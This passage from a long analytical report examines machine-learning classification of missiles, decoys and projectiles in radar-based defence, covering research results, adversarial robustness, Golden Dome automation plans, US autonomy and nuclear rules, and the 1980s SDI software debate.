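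*Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* (2021) uses simulated signatures of this kind. The cone-shaped targets wobbled at angles of 4 to 12 degrees and the debris tumbled at 90 degrees, both at 0.25 to 3 turns a second. No object had an angle between 12 and 90 degrees, which makes the two classes easier to separate than they might be in a real cloud of objects. The study also does not address the harder problem of decoys, because a cone-shaped decoy that wobbled like a warhead would belong in the same class as the warhead.

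The viewing angle also changes the signature, because a radar measures only motion along its line of sight. At 60 degrees to the line of sight, the frequencies in the example halve. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* (2022) corrects for this by stretching the image, in this case by a factor of two, before the network receives it. The study used models of three kinds of cone, a cylinder and two plates. The correction requires knowing the angle, which a radar can estimate from the object's path if the object points the way it is travelling, but an attacker could release a warhead pointing elsewhere.

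*A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (2022) combines changes in radar cross section with range profiles, which show how strongly each part of an object reflects along the line of sight. A separate classifier scores each kind of data, and the program takes a weighted average of the scores. If the first classifier gives a 60 per cent chance of a warhead and the second 20 per cent, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the result is 32 per cent. Here too the echoes came from simulations of metal cones, cylinders and a combination of the two.

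*Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews traditional and deep-learning methods and treats recognition as a central problem of missile defence. Simulation remains common in radar recognition. In *Radar Target Recognition Based on Electromagnetic Scattering Characteristics and Simulated Echo Data* (2026), Liu, Cui and colleagues trained a network on simulated echoes to cope with noise and clutter. Researchers can simulate as many labelled examples as they want, but they also decide how the classes differ.

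### Real projectiles on a Saab radar

*Improving classification of ballistic, non-cooperative radar targets* (Tennebø, 2022), a master's thesis, reports a rare test on real military tracks. The recordings came from ARTHUR, a radar made by the Swedish company Saab that tracks shells, mortar bombs and rockets in flight and estimates where they came from and where they will land. Knowing the type of projectile improves both estimates. Tennebø worked for Saab's Norwegian subsidiary, which supplied the data.

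Saab had recorded more than 200,000 tracks, but Tennebø could find trustworthy labels for only 2,259, about 1 per cent. During live firings, crews had often reported the ammunition by radio, sometimes across a language barrier, and someone had noted it by hand. The recordings also included birds, helicopters and other projectiles. Matching tracks to projectiles took up much of the work.

The thesis compares Saab's second-generation classifier with several machine-learning methods. XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, performed best.

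| Projectile | Tracks | Saab's classifier | Best XGBoost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light mortar | 192 | 56.6% | 97.7% |
| Heavy mortar | 836 | 82.2% | 99.3% |
| Light gun | 37 | 83.7% | 95.9% |
| Heavy gun | 892 | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Light rocket | 286 | 84.3% | 95.6% |
| Heavy rocket | 16 | 0% | 95.8% |
| All | 2,259 | 85.2% | 98.4% |

The improvement is large, but mostly in telling light projectiles from heavy ones. Saab's classifier scores 96.9 per cent when it only has to distinguish mortars, guns and rockets. The neural network did worse than the tree-based models, reaching 91.1 per cent on four summary features, compared with 97.9 per cent for XGBoost. Tennebø thought there were probably too few tracks to train networks designed for time series.

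The new method, XGBoost, was also quick. Before its final tuning, it was right 96.4 per cent of the time using the first second of data and 97.9 per cent using the first six seconds. It took longer to classify heavy rockets, with accuracy rising from 65 per cent after one second to 81 per cent after six.

### Testing on more of the same

All 16 heavy rockets came from a single firing session, and all 37 light-gun rounds came from two. Tennebø tested the models by dividing the tracks into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. For heavy rockets, each model trained on about 13 tracks and was tested on the other three from the same session. A model could therefore have scored just as well by learning only where the launcher stood relative to the radar.

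There are signs that this happened to some degree. The projectile's speed towards or away from the radar contributed 46 per cent to the decisions, more than any other feature. Tennebø points out that a single reading of this speed depends heavily on the direction of fire, and that in principle any type of projectile could produce it. He thought the model might have found a useful combination of features that people had missed, or that the heavy rockets might have flown along similar paths.

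Holding back whole sessions for testing would be stricter, but the heavy rockets came from only one session, so none would be left for training. ROME's test at Lincoln Laboratory had the same weakness for five of its six vehicle types. Tennebø recommends collecting data on heavy rockets and light guns from more varied firings, and expects those to be harder to classify.

The thesis reports the 98.4 per cent with an error margin that rounds to zero. That margin measures how much the average varied when the test was repeated on the same tracks. Even if all 2,259 tracks were independent, chance alone would leave a margin of about half a percentage point, and tracks from the same session are not independent. Tennebø also tuned the model's settings on tracks he later used to test it, which probably made the score a little too high.

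The model could also have trouble with data from a different radar. All the tracks came from third-generation ARTHUR radars, and about a quarter of the model's decisions depended on the timing of the radar's own pulses. Those readings could mean something else on a radar that spaced its pulses differently.

An opponent can change the objects as well. In the micro-Doppler example, a network learns that small frequency shifts mean a cone and large ones mean debris. If the attacker lets the warhead tumble, its shift rises from 87 to 628 hertz, and the network may class it as debris. Tumbling would make the warhead less accurate, but an attacker aiming at a city might accept that. A score of 99 per cent on simulated wobbling cones would not reveal this failure, because the test set would contain no tumbling warheads.

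### Small changes to a signal

In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024), Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde measured how easily micro-Doppler networks fail. They trained two convolutional networks on 1,752 real radar recordings of people doing six activities, such as walking, sitting down or picking up an object. They then shifted the recordings in time by up to 20 steps of about four to eight milliseconds each. In a separate test, they used adversarial examples, which are recordings with small changes that an algorithm has calculated to mislead the network.

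| Network and input | Normal test | Worst time shift | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequency over time | 86% | 76% | 0% |
| B, frequency over time | 89% | 77% | 0% |
| A, repetition rates | 88% | 85% | 58% |
| B, repetition rates | 85% | 86% | 27% |
| A, repetition rates, trained on adversarial examples | 87% | 83% | 81% |
| B, repetition rates, trained on adversarial examples | 87% | 86% | 80% |

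The two networks had looked equally sound in the normal test. Shifting the whole pattern to a different speed made both very confident that a person picking up an object was walking. They had learned another shortcut, associating walking with overall speed more than with limb movement.

The researchers got much better results by changing the input. For each speed v, they measured how strongly the signal S repeated at each rate f:

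C(v, f) = | Σ_t S(v, t) e^(−2πift) |.

Shifting the recording in time by τ multiplies the sum by e^(−2πifτ), which has a magnitude of 1, so C stays the same, although in practice a shift also brings in a little new data at one end of the recording. The network can therefore no longer rely on when a movement happened. The 2022 study of viewing angles also used this kind of input for missile-like shapes.

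Adversarial examples calculated for one network also worked against the other. Those calculated for network B cut network A's accuracy from 86 to 39 per cent when both used frequency over time. An attacker might therefore not need a copy of the defence's software, but the two networks had learned from the same data, and an attacker might not have data close to the defence's. Czerkawski and colleagues also changed the processed signal. To do the same in space, an attacker would have to shape a moving object's echo precisely enough for the changes to survive the radar's processing, which is much harder. The drop in accuracy from small time shifts is more worrying in practice because it can happen without an attacker.

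The radar recorded people, and a wobbling cone repeats its motion more regularly than someone sitting down, so the percentages cannot be applied to missile defence. They do show that a network can score well on held-back recordings from the same collection and still have learned the wrong thing.

### Confidence and refusal

Most neural classifiers turn their internal scores z into percentages with

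p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The percentages a network assigns to its classes always add up to 100, even if the object belongs to none of them. Suppose a network trained to recognise bare warheads, balloons and debris is given data on a warhead inside a balloon, and its scores for the three classes are 1, 4 and 0. The formula turns these into a 94 per cent chance of an empty balloon and a 5 per cent chance of a warhead. Nothing in the result shows that the network was never trained on such an object.

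A classifier is well calibrated if its percentages match how often it is right. Of 100 objects that it rates 1 per cent likely to be warheads, about one should be a warhead. If five are, a defence that ignores all 100 will let through five times as many warheads as planned. Accuracy alone does not reveal the problem, because the classifier could still rank the objects in the right order.

Combining sensors can improve accuracy and make overconfidence worse. If two radars each give an 80 per cent chance of one type of drone over another, and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule raises the combined figure to

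0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94 per cent.

If both are wrong for the same reason, the true figure may still be close to 80. Potter, Akcakaya and colleagues (2024), in *Multistatic-Radar RCS-Signature Recognition of Aerial Vehicles*, tested such a rule on seven drones. When the signal was no stronger than the noise, it was 36 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than a single radar and 14 per cent more accurate than simple averaging. They simulated the flights, using radar echoes that an earlier project had measured in a test chamber with the drones' propellers still. The same measurements supplied both the training and the test data, so the classifier was never tested on a drone it had not been trained on. They used simpler models than deep networks, and list overconfidence and poor performance on unfamiliar data among the unsolved problems of deep networks in this field.

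Another approach makes the network report how much evidence it has. *Fast UAV classification based on radar trajectory sequences* (2025) applies it to drones and birds. In the usual version, a network with K classes gives each class an amount of evidence e_k, and the program calculates

p_k = (e_k + 1) / (Σe + K) and u = K / (Σe + K),

where u is the remaining uncertainty. With two classes and one unit of evidence for a drone, the chance of a drone is 67 per cent and u is also 67 per cent. With 18 units, the chance is 95 per cent and u falls to 10. The program adds up evidence as the track grows, giving older readings less influence. On real radar data it made fewer false alarms and missed fewer drones than the methods it was compared with. No bird is trying to pass for a drone, however, and a good decoy could supply plenty of misleading evidence.

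Saab's classifier could return "None" instead of a projectile type, and did so for 57 of the 2,259 projectiles. Excluding those raises its accuracy only from 85.2 to about 87.4 per cent. It returned "None" for one of the 16 heavy rockets and labelled the other 15 as light ones, so the option prevented almost no errors on the type it classified worst. Tennebø suggested rejecting classifications with low probabilities, which might also filter out birds and aircraft, but left this for future work. He thought an engineer who knew what was missing from the data could build in safeguards that a learned model would lack.

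Even a well-judged refusal would leave a missile defence to decide, as with ROME, whether to fire at the unidentified object.

### From a label to a shot

A radar's classification can lead to weapons fire. Tennebø describes how the ARTHUR radar sends reports to a command system connected to weapons, either with a person's approval or automatically within seconds of detection. Users can limit automatic reports to projectiles launched from or falling in chosen areas, or to cases where the radar has located the launcher precisely enough.

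Tennebø argues that better classification makes this chain more humane. Troops and civilians get earlier warnings and fewer false ones, which helps preserve their trust. A more precise estimate of the launcher's position lets the defender return fire on a smaller area with less ammunition, which reduces the danger to civilians.

Tennebø uses autonomous weapons as a comparison and presents arguments on both sides. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers, partly because they could hold fire even at the risk of being destroyed. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss warn that the way armed forces use such weapons may end up setting the rules. Tennebø responds that people in combat are unpredictable too, but he considers Arkin's goal out of reach with the technology of the time.

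He concludes that his work improves accuracy and does not concern autonomy or human control, though he concedes that people find machine learning hard to oversee. In practice, accuracy is harder to separate from autonomy and human control. If a user has set the reports to go out automatically, a wrong label may shift the estimated position of a launcher before anyone has examined it, and higher accuracy could persuade commanders to automate more of the chain.

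Tennebø preferred decision trees partly because engineers can read them, which he considered important in a defence industry that must account for its products. But the tuned model contained hundreds of trees, each with up to 401 branching points and end points. He proposed looking for a much simpler model that was somewhat less accurate but still beat Saab's classifiers, so that engineers could check how it reached its classifications.

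## Golden Dome and the present rules on who decides

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a planned American defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The existing GMD system was meant to stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, while Golden Dome is also supposed to counter Russia and China. It would connect existing sensors and interceptors with new ones, some of them in orbit, through a shared command system. How much the command system may do without a person's approval is still unsettled, and the Pentagon has meanwhile been revising its general rules on automation.

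### Two stages

General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who directs the programme, described its goals at a conference in Ohio on 17 September 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the system is meant to protect the country by 2028 against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on its leaders. A fuller version, with lasers and other new technology, is meant to follow by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that did everything Trump's order called for, but the Pentagon refused to brief the office on the system's design.

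The 2028 version may look much like what the United States already has. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* infers from remarks by Guetlein, the program's director, that it could be GMD with some Patriot and other shorter-range batteries, plus extra protection for Washington and the headquarters that controls nuclear forces. If that is right, the system will have the same trouble with decoys as GMD. In *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), Guetlein told senators that adversaries were adding decoys and other aids to their missiles. He also said the technology Golden Dome needs "exists today", but did not explain how the system would tell a decoy from a warhead.

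### Deciding while the engines burn

The programme is meant to counter decoys by hitting missiles before they release any. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, which supports the programme, lists interceptors in orbit that would strike during the boost phase or soon afterwards. Twelve companies are developing prototypes, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

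A boost-phase defence has to distinguish an attacking missile from a satellite launch or a test missile that will land in the sea, rather than pick a warhead out of a cloud of objects. Dichter's program was wrong about the type of flight roughly 12 per cent of the time.

There is also very little time to decide. North Korea's Hwasong-18 probably burns for about 170 seconds, and notice of a launch may take up to a minute to reach the ground. If an interceptor needed 90 seconds to arrive, 20 seconds would be left to classify the rocket, decide whether to shoot and send the order.

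Dual phenomenology is hard to apply on that schedule, because a missile's engines have usually stopped by the time ground radars detect it. Unless the United States puts a different kind of sensor in orbit, it would have to fire a boost-phase interceptor on infrared evidence alone. The defenders have to judge that an attack is under way and fire almost in one step. A mistake could destroy another country's satellite launcher or test missile, and that country might regard the interception as an attack.

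### What Guetlein said about automation

On 14 September 2026 Guetlein told an Air & Space Forces Association conference that in peacetime the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop". As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation." *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), an article that supports the programme, quotes these remarks. In April he had already called the shield "layered, integrated, and automated", according to *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for artificial intelligence in the command system.

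The quoted phrases don't specify which decisions would move to the machine. A person could be "in the loop" by approving every shot, or by approving a plan that covers hundreds of them. The threat could "accelerate" because missiles are faster, there are more of them, or a crisis has begun. Gopalaswamy and Dant compare the arrangement to a slider and ask who moves it, which engagements the system would not carry out, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to make the slider move. If a crisis moved it, the system would be most automated when a false warning was most dangerous.

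Officials were still deciding who would do what that autumn. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) quotes Colonel Kevin Stonerook, deputy commander of the task force preparing to operate the system, as saying "there's a lot we still have to figure out". According to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*, a planning session in late October was to define the roles of its three main operations centres.

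DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests, including one at White Sands in New Mexico in June, checked command software and new links between sensors and weapons. A group of nine companies is guiding the network's development. In November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that few details were available. Nothing published shows whether the tests included decoys or how often the software misclassified anything.

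The links would separate the people who fire from the sensor that made the classification. In most air-defence units today, a radar, a control station and interceptors work as a single set. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force, wants to be able to combine "any sensor, best shooter" across the country. That would help a crew as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado in 2003, but it could also spread one radar's wrong classification to every weapon on the network.

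The Army has been planning to reduce its crews' workload. In 2025 its missile programme chief, Lozano, said the first step was to list every function that operators perform at their terminals and then find the data behind each one. He wanted AI-enabled, remotely operated units to be ready for Golden Dome after 2027, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). Defense One (2025) reported a proposal for fire-control software that would cut the people needed from a dozen to "two men in a can". Its proponent described this as moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", but also said the software would give recommendations, which would make it advisory. If it could also fire by itself, the two people would have far more to supervise.

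### One alert, several uses

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was seeking proposals for AI software to identify threats in space and incoming missiles. The unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* states that existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that are close together and keeping descriptions of threats current. The new software would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. It would issue alerts with confidence scores, explain its reasoning and record where the data came from.

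The request requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software must normally take in 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but also handle bursts about 200 times as large. Companies can strengthen their bids by staying below two seconds during these bursts. The request gives no figure for accuracy, such as a maximum for leakage or false alarms, but it favours bidders who can show large improvements over existing systems.

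Five seconds matters little in a midcourse phase of 20 minutes or more, but it would use up a quarter of the 20 seconds available in the boost-phase example above.

The alerts are meant to support an analyst, a supervisor or an automated process. Peck (2026) writes in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software would help human operators and other machines. If it gives an object a 95 per cent chance of being an RV, the consequences of that estimate depend on who or what receives the alert.

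| The alert goes to | What happens next | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's screen | The analyst examines the evidence and may recommend a shot | Advisory |
| Fire control, with time for a person to object | An interceptor launches unless the supervisor stops it | Supervised |
| Fire control, with no time or means to object | An interceptor launches | Autonomous |

If the scores are well calibrated, one in 20 alerts at that level will be wrong. An analyst with a minute to check the data might catch some of the errors. If alerts launched interceptors automatically, each error would waste at least one interceptor. The alert's explanation would also be much less useful, since nobody would read it until after the shot.

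A supervisor's usefulness depends on the number of alerts as well as their speed. Someone who needs ten seconds to check each alert could review 120 in a 20-minute midcourse phase, but only two in 20 seconds. If the software sent more, the person would have to approve them in groups or let them pass, though the connection would still formally count as supervised.

The software is also supposed to keep updating its models of how weapons perform. Updates might correct an outdated description of an enemy missile, which would otherwise mislead software like that used in the 1997 flight test. They might also spread a mistaken intelligence report to every system connected to the software, and operators would have to relearn how the software behaves. The request asks for documentation that would let the government evaluate the models, but this would help only if somebody tested each important change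 before it reached the weapons.

### The rules for weapons

The main American policy on automated weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it.

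The directive exempts some defensive systems from that review. The exemption covers weapons that choose and engage targets other than people, under an operator's supervision, to defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against an attack too sudden or too large for people to handle one target at a time. Patriot's automatic mode fits this description well, but Golden Dome fits it poorly because the exemption is for local defence and an interceptor in orbit would be protecting a continent. A fully automatic Golden Dome would therefore probably need the senior review, though officials could approve it there.

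The directive treats some homing weapons as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target or group of targets before launch. An officer who sends an interceptor at a cloud of objects has arguably selected a group of targets, even though the kill vehicle then selects which object to hit without human input. Under this definition, the kill vehicle might count as semi-autonomous although no person can review its most important choice.

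Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 had already given the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The revision was due in early September, so the 2023 exemptions may not last.

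The American military changed its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It describes possible future practice and does not authorise any particular weapon.

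Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is hard to reconcile with GMD's kill vehicle, which selects its own target, unless the official did not count the vehicle's software as AI or its choice as a critical decision. Similarly, the doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, although Patriot has been able to fire by itself since the 1980s.

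The pressure towards automation extends beyond missile defence. In early October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon had set deadlines for planning the command.

### The rules for nuclear weapons

American policy is firmer about nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters for warning systems because a report of incoming missiles would inform such a decision. The promise doesn't forbid software from classifying launches, but it implies that a person must still be involved when the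 result goes to the president.

In its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The act puts this principle into law as a statement of policy, but it sets no technical standard for warning software and does not define how much a person must know before acting.

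In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was brief and included no means of verification. It covered the order to use a nuclear weapon but not software whose output might persuade a leader to give that order.

Taken together, these rules cover the decisions unevenly.

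| Rule | Is an attack happening? | Which object is the warhead? | Fire interceptors? | Retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not covered | Covered as part of a weapon's choice of target | Human judgement required, but not approval of each shot | No specific nuclear rule |
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Human involvement where it informs a nuclear decision | Not covered | Not covered | Human in the loop |
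| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | General protection for nuclear safeguards | Not covered | Not covered | Positive human action |
| US-China statement (2024) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Human control |

The table treats interceptors as conventional weapons, which American ones are, so Golden Dome could fire by itself and satisfy every nuclear rule in the table. It might still affect a nuclear decision. If its software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and fired, the president would receive a report that the United States was already defending itself. That report would be harder to doubt than a warning on a screen, even though both would come from the same mistaken classification.

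### Russia and China

Russia was not a party to the 2024 statement. Its best-known automated nuclear system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Former Soviet officers have said its designers considered a fully automatic version but left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. A senior Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. How much of it now works without people is not publicly known.

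Western analysts generally believe that Russia's interceptors around Moscow carry nuclear warheads, so a decision to defend the city could also be a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a move towards launching a retaliatory strike on warning, before enemy missiles land. China has been building early-warning satellites and large radars for this purpose. This posture leaves people less time to check a classification, whatever the software is allowed to do. The public evidence is much clearer about how China's forces are changing than about who in them assesses an attack. It does not support claims that either country has handed the assessment to AI.

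### A hypothetical missile and a telephone call

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic were in a dispute over limits on the use of the Claude AI models that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. The dispute centered on a hypothetical missile attack.

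The Washington Post reported in February that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an ICBM launched at the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered in effect that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. No public record shows which account is right, and both sides were arguing their case in a contract dispute.

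Even if the official's version is accurate, the example does not specify what Claude would have been doing. It might have summarised sensor reports for an officer, recommended how to divide interceptors among targets, or given the order to fire. Only the last would clearly have fallen under the company's objection to fully autonomous weapons. Calling the company during a 40-minute flight would waste time, and calling during the boost phase would be useless, so both parties would have to agree on permitted uses before an attack. That raises the question of whether a company may restrict its customer, but the answer would not determine whether the customer keeps a person in control.

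### The argument over speed

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defence for research and engineering, says Golden Dome's command system must be fully autonomous because people cannot manage attacks of the speed and size it would face (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a side that lets machines decide can act faster than one that waits for a person, so human review may be both a safeguard and a disadvantage. The article applies this mainly to cyber operations and regards weapons that kill as a harder case.

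Gopalaswamy and Dant agree that people could not approve each shot in a large attack. A space-based interceptor has only one chance to hit, and it can reach a missile only if its orbit brings it close enough. With hundreds of launches at once, something has to assign interceptors to missiles within seconds and decide which missiles to leave for later layers of the defence. But the 2028 version is meant to defend against a much smaller attack. If it relies mainly on midcourse interceptors, officers would have minutes to decide whether to fire, and the case for full automation would be weaker than Porter's description suggests. A boost-phase defence, however, leaves little time to decide even against a single missile.

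They also show that leaving a decision to people does not guarantee that anyone will make it. In December 2023, drones flew over a military base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. The next month, an attack drone reached an American outpost in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning. No one fired at it, and it killed three soldiers. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had made the opposite mistake by firing at a friendly aircraft.

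Their remedy is to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn civilians of a rocket within seconds of a radar detection, without human involvement. The comparison supports preparation better than automatic fire, because a false interception could bring down an aircraft or a foreign rocket, while a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Israel has also tested its rules in thousands of real launches, and nobody has comparable experience of intercepting ICBMs during their boost phase.

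Gopalaswamy and Dant write from the point of view of the companies that hope to build the system, and argue that the government should pay separately for the rules and models behind the system's decisions. They found that contracts so far had covered interceptors, satellites and launches, but not the rules for turning sensor data into a decision to fire. This seems to conflict with the fact that a nine-company group is already working on the command network, but a network can exist before anyone has written the rules for using it.

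Critics doubt that rules written in advance keep people responsible. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that software following months-old instructions now makes decisions before any accountable person can reconstruct them. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, a series from the US National Defense University, warns that an automated system can also rely on data shaped by its own earlier actions and so reinforce its mistakes. In missile defence, this could happen if one sensor's label guided where the others looked, and the system then counted their reports as independent support. The series accepts more automation for urgent operations, as long as people keep the authority and ability to intervene. They may lack that ability in the last seconds of an interception.

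The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is more concerned with what happens before a launch. It describes AI that would help predict when an enemy is about to use a nuclear weapon, so that the United States could disable the weapon first. According to the Atlantic Council, Trump's order includes this kind of pre-emption in Golden Dome. The software would have to distinguish preparations for an attack from an exercise or routine maintenance. No missile would be in flight yet, so infrared satellites and radars could not confirm the prediction, and waiting until they could would defeat the purpose. Even with a human in the loop, the United States would start the war it was trying to prevent if that person approved a strike based on a mistaken prediction.

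## The reasons for leaving the decision to people

Many of the arguments for leaving a nuclear decision to people date from the 1980s, when the false warnings were recent and the United States was planning President Reagan's missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Computer scientists made several of them. Some of these arguments were meant to stop a system from being built at all, so they give weaker support for building it and putting a person in charge.

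### One attack in 100,000 events

Warning sensors pick up thousands of harmless events, and no country has yet suffered a nuclear missile attack. Suppose that one event in 100,000 is an attack, and that a classifier recognises 99 per cent of attacks but also mistakes 0.1 per cent of harmless events for attacks. In 100,000 events it gives about 100 false warnings and, on average, 0.99 true ones. The chance that a given warning is true is

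0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent.

The defence can ask for confirmation from a second sensor of the same quality. If the two sensors' errors are independent, only 0.1 false warnings get past both, along with 0.98 true ones, and the chance rises to

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.1) ≈ 91 per cent.

In exchange, the defence misses 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1. This arithmetic explains the value of dual phenomenology.

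Most of the gain depends on independence.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false warning | False warnings confirmed, per 100,000 events | Share of confirmed warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1% | 1 | 49% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | 1% |

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) agreed that satellites and radars were very unlikely to give false warnings together in normal circumstances. But he distrusted very low failure rates that engineers had calculated by assuming that failures were independent. At the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama in 1975, for example, a fire in one cable tray disabled many backup safety systems.

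A fault downstream of both sensors bypasses the check, as the faulty chip did in June 1980. NORAD was then holding about 2,500 routine conferences a year, so 100,000 events would take about 40 years. If one fault in those 40 years looked like a confirmed attack, the share of warnings that were true would fall from 91 to 47 per cent. At NORAD's estimated rate, there would be about 100 such faults in 40 years. If all of them looked like confirmed attacks, the share would fall back to 1 per cent.

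The rarity of real attacks is a reason to demand more evidence, but a computer can apply the same arithmetic without a person. Demanding more evidence also has a drawback. Barbara Marsh, a Navy lieutenant, pointed out in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985) that making a mistaken launch less likely makes it more likely that the country fails to respond to a real attack. A person improves the odds only by contributing something that the sensors and software have not already counted.

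### Software that nobody can try out

In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent years on software for military aircraft, resigned from a panel advising the SDI programme on computing. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight essays he submitted with his resignation.

Parnas starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. An engineer who has tested a beam under loads of 10 and 12 tonnes can predict how it will behave under 11, because a small change in load produces a small change in the result. Software has an enormous number of states, and a small change in the input can send the program down a path that nobody has run. Programmers therefore depend on trial and error. Parnas had known programmers to fly by helicopter to Navy ships to correct software, and he wrote of debugging notes on the walls of trucks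 that carried computers in Vietnam.

SDI's software would have no such chance to improve, because it would have to work in its first battle, against missiles and decoys whose characteristics the attacker could change that day. Mathematical proof could not make up for this. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, while a Pentagon study estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million. A proof also shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an unknown attack.

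Parnas's former panel, the Eastport Study Group, replied that December in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It accepted that nobody could test a full-scale defence short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 hits from 100 missiles, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. The panel wanted the defence's satellites to work in loosely connected groups so that, by the same principle, testing a few parts would indicate how the whole would perform. It estimated that, in certain cases, tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

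Borning doubted that connecting the groups loosely would solve the problem. Each group would still have to do the whole job of defence. The groups would also still affect one another, because they would have to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and one group could create noise in another's sensors by destroying a warhead. The comparison with missiles also does not hold if every group uses the same mistaken description of a warhead, because they would then all fail together.

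*A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, collects other replies. Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software. Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T Bell Laboratories argued that the telephone network already had most of the necessary features. But other Bell Laboratories engineers told Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when first connected to that network, even after rigorous tests.

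Brooks also asked how good the software needed to be. Parnas answered that software cannot count as good enough unless its users have firm grounds for judging how well it works. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure.

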